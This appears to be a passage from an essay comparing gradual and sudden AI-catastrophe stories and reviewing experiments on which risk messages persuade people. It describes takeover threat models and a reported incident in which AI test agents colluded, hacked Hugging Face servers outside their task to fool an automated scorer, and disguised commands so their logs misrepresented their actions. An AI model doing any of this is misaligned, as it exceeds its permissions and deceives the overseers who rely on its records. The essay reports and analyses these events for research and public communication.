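Even a sympathetic reader can question the steps in a sudden story. A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine agreed that AI research would be automated and that progress would then be very quick. But the reviewer found some "very generous assumptions" in the scenario and thought it read more like "a backwards rationalisation" of how a singularity could happen than a moderate forecast.

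Writers can't fully satisfy sceptics, partly because a superintelligence would have ideas that the writers don't, and partly because responsible writers leave out the details that sceptics most want. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* doesn't explain how somebody might use AI to carry out a catastrophic terrorist attack, on the grounds that a fuller description would do more harm than good. The same reasoning applies to stories in which an AI system uses a virus.

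### Terminators

Sudden stories also remind people of films. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* called takeover by AI "the stuff of science fiction" and said it distracted from more mundane and much more likely risks. People who warn about AI have often rejected this comparison. In March 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in the *Terminator* films was "for real". Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and that crazy science fiction had damaged work on the problem.

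In *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* (2022), a blogger called skluug argued that AI risk does resemble the films, apart from the time travel. Skynet, the films' military computer system, attacks because its operators panic and try to switch it off, not because it hates anybody. Researchers have a similar worry, that an AI system might remove people because they could interfere with its aims. The films are less realistic about the fighting, in which humans stand a chance against the machines because the story needs them to.

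According to skluug, people deny that the danger from AI resembles *Terminator* because they know the film sounds silly and don't want to sound silly themselves. This can easily backfire. Listeners who are told that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*, and then hear a description of machines killing everyone, will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Something similar happened to the programmer and writer Butterick, who argues in *Domination* that AI is much more likely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly described goal than by turning evil as in science fiction. People begin to roll their eyes at roughly that point, and one friend called Butterick a "religious zealot".

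Films can also help. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out a few years after a comet hit Jupiter, around the time efforts to track asteroids won lasting political support. But Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other dangers, and the comet had given people a real collision to look at. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias later sided with skluug, but admitted that most people who saw the Terminator films long ago remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights and have forgotten why the machines attacked.

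A catastrophe story's likeness to fiction is very weak evidence for or against it. Screenwriters choose plots that make good films, so they would have written about killer robots whether or not the danger was real. But the likeness can still stop people from considering the argument, because they don't want to look ridiculous for bringing up something that sounds like The Terminator. This affects sudden stories much more than gradual ones, since someone who brings up lobbying or falling wages risks seeming dull rather than ridiculous.

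One post ranks catastrophes by how embarrassing they would be to suffer. A terrorist attack carried out with a badly guarded AI model is among the most embarrassing, because it would mean that "we weren't even trying". The least embarrassing is an AI system that improves itself so fast that it overwhelms people who had made serious preparations. That speed may also make it the most embarrassing catastrophe to predict.

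### Takeover without a genius

Sudden stories need a brilliant AI partly because they give it capable opponents. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that writers have made catastrophe harder to cause than it has to be. Many of them seem to be answering a sceptic who assumes that humans will defend themselves sensibly. The post doubts this and gives some examples. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the signal that marked a model's answers as good or bad, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and found out after the training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her own email account, and it started deleting messages. It carried on when she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer.

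In one of the post's scenarios, AI systems only slightly more capable than humans work with human sympathisers to develop a deadly virus. The research is slow, needs many experiments, and appears partly on public blogs and forums. Those who are worried have no power to stop it, and those who could are busy or have heard from interested parties that the danger is exaggerated. In other scenarios, a company leaves out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%, or a government orders a laboratory to turn its safeguards off. Kaveh's chess comparison applies differently here, since "ordinary chess is sufficient against an opponent who keeps forgetting the rules".

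Mistakes like these can be fatal even if they aren't typical. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* observes that if one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing it requires the mistake to be obvious to everyone who could make it. Suppose that 20 companies could each make such a mistake, and that each independently has a 95% chance of avoiding it. The chance that all 20 avoid it is only about 36%.

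This is a fair reply to people who reject sudden stories because no machine could be so clever. It is less effective against Steckler, because incompetence can also protect us. A military that takes decades to give up its horses or its floppy disks could not hand its weapons over to AI by 2030. One commenter on the post argued that AI research depends on many things working properly, and that a sufficiently incompetent world might wreck its own chip factories before it built anything able to kill everyone. Another hoped that a near miss would frighten organisations into being more careful.

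A low-competence story keeps the malice and mass death that make sudden stories alarming, without requiring readers to believe in a machine that can outwit everybody. But they do have to believe that people could read about the virus on a public forum and still fail to stop it. Many will say that somebody would surely step in, which is what Ben says about the gradual story.

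## What have experiments found about which AI risk messages move people?

No known experiment has compared how separate groups of readers react to a gradual story and a sudden story matched for length, quality and death toll. Researchers have tested short arguments, newspaper headlines, stories about single victims, campaign messages and an evening lecture. Many of these contain parts of the gradual or the sudden story, so they provide indirect evidence about how the two kinds of story differ in their effects.

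Researchers also measured different reactions. Some asked people how likely they thought a catastrophe was, some asked how worried they were, and a few asked what they would do about it. As Anna's answers showed, a story can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Short arguments

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out each argument in a few sentences. Grace and Young also tested the arguments in a casual poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or lose much of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again.

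In the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. About 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Some arguments raised estimates more than others.

| Argument | What it claims | Effect on people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | Among the best |
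| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Among the best |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Among the best |
| Second species | AI comes to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with bad goals gain power and control the future | Middle |
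| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people leave most decisions to it | Middle |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition produces results that nobody wants, and AI intensifies it | Among the worst |

Arguments about people and their tools did better than arguments about hostile machines, but this doesn't favour gradual stories, because none of the top three is a gradual story. One is about a few people using AI to get their way, another could end with an engineered virus, and the third is explicitly about speed. The argument about inferiority, in which people hand over decisions because AI makes better ones, is much closer to a gradual story, and it did no better than the arguments about hostile machines. The argument closest to the Production Web was among the worst.

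That last result is not a fair test of the Production Web. The AI Impacts list gives only a two-sentence argument that competition can reward whatever behaviour survives best, or push well-meaning rivals into taking risks, and that AI will intensify such competition. It doesn't describe harm to anyone, while Critch's story includes banks, factories and a shortage of oxygen.

The poll also included a decoy, an argument that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It ranked third from the bottom for raising people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but third from the top for being compelling. People may have meant that it was a good argument about music, in which case a high rating doesn't show that a reader has accepted any danger. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

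The decoy also did about as well as some of the real arguments, which suggests that much of the ranking is noise. If the groups in the main round were equal, about 45 people read each argument. With the overall shares, about nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it. The gap between those shares is 5 percentage points, but its standard error in a group of 45 is

√((0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²) ÷ 45) ≈ 0.09,

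or 9 percentage points. Two or three people changing their answers could move an argument several places up or down the table.

Presentation also mattered a lot. In an early round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. An argument from expert opinion did worst in the main round, probably because readers saw that typical experts put the risk between 0.4% and 5%. The median estimate in the poll was 11%, so many readers learned that experts were less worried than they were themselves.

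### A lecture and a reading test

An hour-long event with a speaker changed people's views more than a few sentences did. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after the event.

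On average, these people put the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. The median moved up one answer option, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the options in that part of the scale were 20 points wide, so a small shift in opinion could have moved it that far. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

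Newcomers moved the most. The average score of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject rose by 12 points, and none of their scores fell. None of the ten self-described experts had a higher score afterward, and two had lower ones.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate was far above that of the Americans in the poll. About half of the 180 attendees did not complete both surveys. No comparison group heard a different talk, so some people may have raised their answers because they had just listened to a speaker argue for a high number. Even so, the ratio of increases to decreases was much higher than in the poll, where only slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

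We also can't learn from the Harvard talk how people respond to a story, because Soares summarised a case and took questions. One study did include a scenario. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on machine learning or had studied it at graduate level, and assigned each person one of four texts. One was a vivid account of the near future from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale.

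Field found no significant effect of any text, though concern seemed to rise slightly. The vivid scenario did about as well as the WIRED article, and the experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. As a rough rule, a comparison of two groups of n people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

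2.8 × σ × √(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. Here σ was about 1.2, so the difference would have to be about 1 point on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive than this, but it could still easily miss a shift of a quarter of a point.

Some of the written answers bear more directly on the contrast between gradual and sudden stories. One expert complained that a text contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from "rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". These two answers fit the usual claim that the sudden story sounds like drama and the gradual one like the real danger. But Field printed only a selection of the answers, and others in that selection held that AI might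 never become generally intelligent.

### Headlines about extinction

A much larger set of experiments also found a shift of about a quarter of a point. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar throughout.

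People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. The third experiment also found an increase of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for the number of tests they had run.

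The experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. This is mildly encouraging for the two kinds of catastrophe story, because many of those present harms are also early stages of a gradual story, and reading about a takeover doesn't seem to make people lose interest in misinformation or jobs.

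People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the existential ones. This fits the idea that readers find ordinary steps easier to believe than extraordinary endings. But the likelihood question covered only the next ten years, and a gradual catastrophe might take longer. The question also did not distinguish slow catastrophes from fast ones.

People rated existential outcomes as roughly equal in impact to present harms, although one would expect human extinction to matter more than a biased hiring system. Perhaps the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference. Or perhaps people who consider an outcome absurd don't spend much time imagining it. If so, believing a story a little more might also make it seem much worse.

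Longer texts can change how people feel about AI without clearly changing their beliefs about losing control of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

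The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more likely if people's views changed than if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. The result was inconclusive for whether humans might lose control of AI, but readers' views on this may still have changed. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. The study also didn't compare these readers with people who had read something else, although the large shift on AI's effect on society is hard to attribute to chance.

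Most of the 815 people in the study read a neutral packet instead. Some of the neutral texts described AI systems as if they thought and made decisions, while others gave the same information in terms of mechanisms and algorithms. The wording made little or no difference to most of the readers' views. Describing an AI system as if it had a mind, at least in passing, doesn't seem to be enough to frighten people. But none of these texts described a system that wanted to hurt anyone, so the result is weak evidence about whether Agent-4's scheming frightens readers.

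### One victim, or the reader's own life

If a gradual story leaves people calm, it may be because it presents its victims as statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment on this led by Tabi Ward. The researchers wrote two short stories about each of several risks, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One story was about a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

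Every story raised concern, and the stories about a single victim raised it more. The difference was small, at 0.06 on the researchers' scale with a standard error of 0.03. Of that 0.06, about 0.04 went together with how vivid people found the story. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, vividness therefore explains the effect. It probably explains some of it, but the researchers varied the victim and not the vividness, so a story might also seem more vivid to people who already find it worrying. (A caption in the summary has the single-victim stories as the less vivid ones, which contradicts the text and is presumably a slip.)

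The most compelling story was about one person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only one set in the future, since the researchers had taken the others from news reports. So a story can worry people even if the events in it haven't happened. The nerve agent was both deadlier and faster-acting than the chatbots, so this result doesn't show that sudden stories are more alarming.

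A gradual story can also have an identifiable victim. A writer could tell the Production Web through one bank manager who loses her customers, then her job, and eventually her water supply. Judging by this experiment, that would make the story slightly more worrying. Sudden stories often already have the advantage of a few named characters in a room.

Another way to make a risk vivid is to put the reader in the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about how an event would affect their own lives. It asks about their circumstances, drafts an opening, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. They tested it on two topics, neither of which was AI risk. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants.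 In the other, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

In the comparison groups, some participants read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of writing a personal story in standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person who wrote a personal story would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 60% of the time.

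| | Cuts to science funding | Attack on satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the satellite attack changed policy views much. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of a gradual story against a sudden one, though it wasn't designed as one. The shortage of specialists is a slow institutional decline that nobody intended, while the satellite attack is abrupt and has a culprit. If this difference explained the result, slow harms could feel as personal as sudden ones and still leave people less willing to support a remedy.

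There are simpler explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less along party lines. They also asked different policy questions in the two experiments because answers to the first set had changed very little. And people who knew less about a subject generally changed more. In the experiment on science funding, the policy views of people who already knew something about it hardly changed, while those of the people least familiar with it rose by 0.32 compared with reading the expert's story.

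The Harvard audience showed a similar pattern, with the largest shifts among newcomers. A message might therefore do well in one group only because it is newer to them than other messages. By late 2026, many readers had seen dozens of articles about AI taking jobs, but fewer had read about an AI system that sabotages its own safety research.

### Messages people would act on

Campaigners usually want people to do more than support a policy in a survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

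They used a forced-choice method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly picked messages, and chose the most and least compelling of the four. Suppose Dan sees messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Jobs then beats the other three, and children and weapons both beat extinction, so his two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of children and weapons unknown.

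A simple way to score a message is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown.

People have to choose a best and a worst message, so they can't give every message a high mark. A message scores zero if people choose it as best and worst equally often. Each person sees a given message about 15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3.3 times, so with 1,063 people each message appears around 3,500 times. This makes the ranking far more reliable than the one in Grace and Young's poll.

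Jobs ranked as the most persuasive theme on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A limitation of this method is that some message always has to rank lower than the others. Dan would give the same answers whether he was happy to sign petitions about both extinction and jobs or would never sign anything. The ranking shows that messages about extinction move people less than messages about jobs, but it can't show whether extinction messages move anyone. Participants also didn't have to sign a real petition.

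It is also unclear what the result means for sudden stories in particular. Trippenbach and colleagues grouped the messages by theme and by tactic, such as storytelling or an appeal to consensus, and not by how fast humans lose control. Their explanation for the poor result covers both types of story. They blame threats that are "diffuse or long-term", which fairly describes a gradual story. They also suggest that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, and that people push away reminders of death. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect messages about AI.

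The other themes don't clearly favour either story. Jobs and inequality both belong to the early part of a gradual story, but jobs ranked first and inequality did badly. Weapons of mass destruction, which fit a sudden story better, ranked between them. People may respond best to what could happen to them or their children. A campaign can also combine several themes in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that worked with both conservatives and liberals and moved from present problems such as jobs to catastrophe.

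Extinction also came last in a British trial with a better measure of action. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research organisation, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act, according to the LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

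The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab rescaled its results. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that it persuaded only a seventh as many people as the environment did. The actual gap between the two could be large or small. But extinction has now ranked last in two countries, using two different methods.

### Belief, alarm and action

If sudden stories alarm people without convincing them, we should find texts that raise worry more than belief. The Doomsday packet is the best candidate, since its readers became gloomier about AI without clearly becoming more convinced that humans could lose control. A pilot study reported by Wilson may be a second case. After spending three minutes reading an article about superintelligence, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. In Grace and Young's poll, only 20% raised their estimate of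 the danger after reading an argument. But the two groups read different texts and answered different questions, and people probably find it easier to tell a researcher they feel more concerned than to give a higher number.

There is less evidence that gradual stories convince people without alarming them. Hoes and Gilardi showed that people find everyday harms more likely than existential ones, but many people also worry about everyday harms. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. No one has shown that people are convinced by the claim that these harms end with humans permanently losing control, or that they stay calm when they hear it.

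Concern about jobs also doesn't automatically lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for gradual stories, which depend on readers seeing their own redundancy as part of something governments could change. Someone could believe the Production Web story and worry about it, yet respond by signing up for an accounting course instead of pressing for government action.

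In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is only a correlation, and people already inclined to sign petitions may also be quicker to get angry. But it might help explain why the extinction message did so badly, since a story in which everyone dies can leave readers frightened or helpless without making them angry at anybody. It may also explain why the environmental message did so well. Pollution and water use give readers a company to be angry with and a data centre that somebody could refuse to approve. On the usual account, these harms should have moved people less, because they build up slowly and no AI system has to scheme to cause them.

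## What do real incidents and trends add to each story?

Most of the messages in these experiments described ordinary present harms or imagined futures. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents did something that looks like the early part of a sudden story, and people trying to explain the danger soon began citing it as an example. Gradual stories have no equivalent event, so people who tell them have to point to trends.

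### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week that followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each one. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As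 far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had disguised a command so that the record showed one action while the agent performed another. The disguises METR found were small tests, though more elaborate ones would have been harder to find. The agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the scorer rather than people.

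### Focus groups before and after

Engagious held two rounds of focus groups that summer to find a message that would win support for AI regulation. The groups were made up of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the script replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped treating catastrophic risk as conjecture, and Engagious judged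 the persuasive effect "sizable".

Participants also began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. If a likeness to films always made people dismiss the danger, these comparisons should have made the message less persuasive. Perhaps the likeness is a problem only until listeners hear that something similar has happened.

This is weak evidence that the incident made the difference. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no participant numbers. Nobody randomly assigned people to scripts, and the second round came after several more weeks of news about AI. The script changed in other ways too. The new version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have prompted people to talk about films. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. A cleaner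 test would use the second script for everyone and vary only whether it included the incident.

The participants may also have heard a simpler story than the one above. Engagious summarises the incident as an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", a sealed-off part of a computer system, then hacked other systems and engaged in deception. The last groups met six days before METR published its findings. A single model breaking out resembles Sable and may be more frightening than hundreds of agents trying to pass a test.

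Participants may have become more worried without changing which policies they would support. In the first round, they favoured all six policies Engagious asked about, including a "kill switch" for AI systems, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The incident seems to have affected participants' beliefs and how alarmed they were, but we can't tell whether it made anyone more willing to act.

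### How much of a takeover was it?

The incident supports some steps of the sudden story much better than others. The agents pursued an aim that OpenAI had not intended, and they gained access to computers they were not supposed to use. They also cooperated without anyone telling them to, as the agents in Cotra's rogue swarm would have to. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack sped up, over 90% quickly joined in. But many of them had the same kind of impossible task, so they had an unusually strong reason to work together.

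The later steps of the takeover story are missing. The agents did not spend months behaving well while they waited for a chance to strike, and they showed no interest in governing people. Anyone worried about a takeover would most want to know whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) sees the attack as a major warning, because another jump this large in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard to stay hidden inside an AI company. Steckler doubts that such incidents are precursors to AI overthrowing governments by force.

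People could agree on every fact about the July incident and still disagree about catastrophe, because the agents attacked only computers. Someone who doubted that AI systems would ever work together against their makers' wishes should have changed their mind in August, but the incident offered very little evidence on whether software could defeat an army. The focus groups became more willing to believe in catastrophe in general, which is more than the incident can establish.

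### Missing jobs and a smaller share

A gradual story would need evidence that institutions are already ceasing to depend on people. Two American trends from 2026 are the obvious candidates.

One trend is a shortage of office jobs. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported this estimate for Axios in November. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers created the gap by not hiring people rather than by laying them off, much like the employers in *Gradual Disempowerment* who stop training accountants.

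The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the gap depends on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. A shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5% of the expected total, or roughly two-thirds of a percentage point a year over the seven years since 2019. If growth was going to slow by that much anyway, there is no shortfall.

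Comparing industries gives slightly stronger evidence. Where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed across the broader economy. Interest rates affect every industry, so they don't easily explain this difference. The pandemic boom might, if the industries that now use AI most also hired too many people during it.

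The other trend is the fall in labour's share of US income, the part of the economy's "giant paycheck" that goes to workers in wages and benefits rather than to profits, dividends, rents and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the official figure at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000. It was the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on the fact that firms have long needed to pay people for their work, so its argument would lead us to expect a falling share.

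But they would expect AI to cause the decline, which started long before AI could do much office work. The economist Brent Neiman writes that the share has been falling for decades, from about 65% after the Second World War, and that many policymakers blame a few large companies for dominating their industries. S&P Global (2026) says the causes are uncertain and probably multiple, including globalisation, technology and the market power of giant firms. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, dates the record low to "before the AI boom even begins".

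The trend alone also doesn't lead to catastrophe. From 2000 to mid-2026 the share fell by 11.1 points, or about 0.42 points a year. At that rate it would take about another 125 years to reach zero. The gradual story therefore depends on the decline speeding up a great deal. The share fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter of 2026, but one quarter is too short to show a new pattern.

### Why a trend persuades less than an attack

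METR could read what the agents wrote as they decided whether to join the attack. An employer who decides not to fill a job often leaves no record of why, so researchers have to infer the reason from totals that several causes could have produced.

Suppose that Ben, the economist who trusted the state to protect people's incomes, thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is already replacing many office workers. If it is, he would expect a shortfall like the one above with 90% probability. If it isn't, he thinks interest rates and the end of the hiring boom would still produce such a shortfall 60% of the time. After seeing the figures, his estimate should be

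(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. Suppose he also thinks that, if AI is replacing these workers, there is a 10% chance that the process ends with humans permanently losing control. His estimate of a catastrophe by this route then rises from 3% to 3.9%. He has good reason to be more confident about the early steps, but the figures tell him nothing about that 10%. It depends on whether governments keep serving citizens whose taxes they no longer need, and employment statistics don't measure that.

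The Hugging Face incident leaves the same gap between the story's early steps and its ending. Readers may overlook the gap more easily here because the incident has a culprit, a victim and a date, which make it feel like a small version of the whole story in a way that a fall in entry-level job postings does not.

Journalists can give a trend a date by picking a threshold. In December 2026, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported in its headline that workers' share had dropped below half for the first time since 1929, using a different measure from the official figure above. The headline turns a gradual decline into a yes-or-no event, as the frozen lake did with temperatures in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and would probably make the decline seem more serious to readers. But anyone who becomes alarmed at that point is reacting to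 a round number, since a fall from 50.1% to 49.9% has no special effect on workers.

The focus groups offer a hint that present troubles don't automatically make a catastrophe believable. Engagious had planned to begin with familiar concerns and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, but it had not foreseen that it would also need a real example of harm. However, the future dangers in its recommended script are people causing catastrophes with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI itself threatening humans. None of these is a gradual loss of control without a villain, and job losses might add more credibility to a story in which they are the first step.

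### "The AI doom scenario you've never heard of"

In October 2026, nearly two years after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced that paper's thesis to a general audience. The headline added that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop". Headlines are meant to attract readers and don't measure what they know, but the editors evidently expected the idea to be new to most people, even though many had been reading about AI and jobs for years. People can know the early steps of a gradual story well without having heard the claim about where those steps lead.

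Obscurity alone doesn't explain why the story lacks force, since most of the focus-group participants had not heard of Hugging Face either, but were horrified once someone told them. CBS had no such event to report, and its article opens with technology companies releasing one digital assistant after another.

Landymore (2026) retold the CBS report for the website Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, adding more vivid examples. One was a hiking trip planned by an AI that left people stranded on a dangerous mountain. Mishaps like this show people trusting AI too much, but the hikers can be rescued and can plan more carefully next time. One of CBS's interviewees, Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates workplace robots, said that many people feel "very powerless" about gradual disempowerment because solving it would take an effort from the whole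 of society.

There is also some evidence about people handing over their judgement. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with its AI model Claude for signs that the AI was undermining users' judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This trend, too, could have other causes, such as a change in who uses Claude or what they use it for.

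To add as much to the gradual story as the Hugging Face incident added to the sudden one, an incident would have to show people trying and failing to take back control. For example, a city might decide to return its benefits office to human staff, then discover that none of its remaining employees know how to run the office and that claimants will go unpaid if it switches the software off. Such an event would have a date and identifiable victims and, unlike the labour figures, would bear directly on whether people can recover.

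A milder case comes from the investigation of the July attack. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also one of the models running in the original experiment. People in Christiano's gradual story also hand this kind of work to AI.

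## Is the story that seems more plausible also the likelier one?

The gradual story feels more believable because most readers have seen a company replace staff with software, while none has seen a machine outwit a government. But both kinds of story also include steps that nobody has seen yet, and the probability of a catastrophe depends on those steps too.

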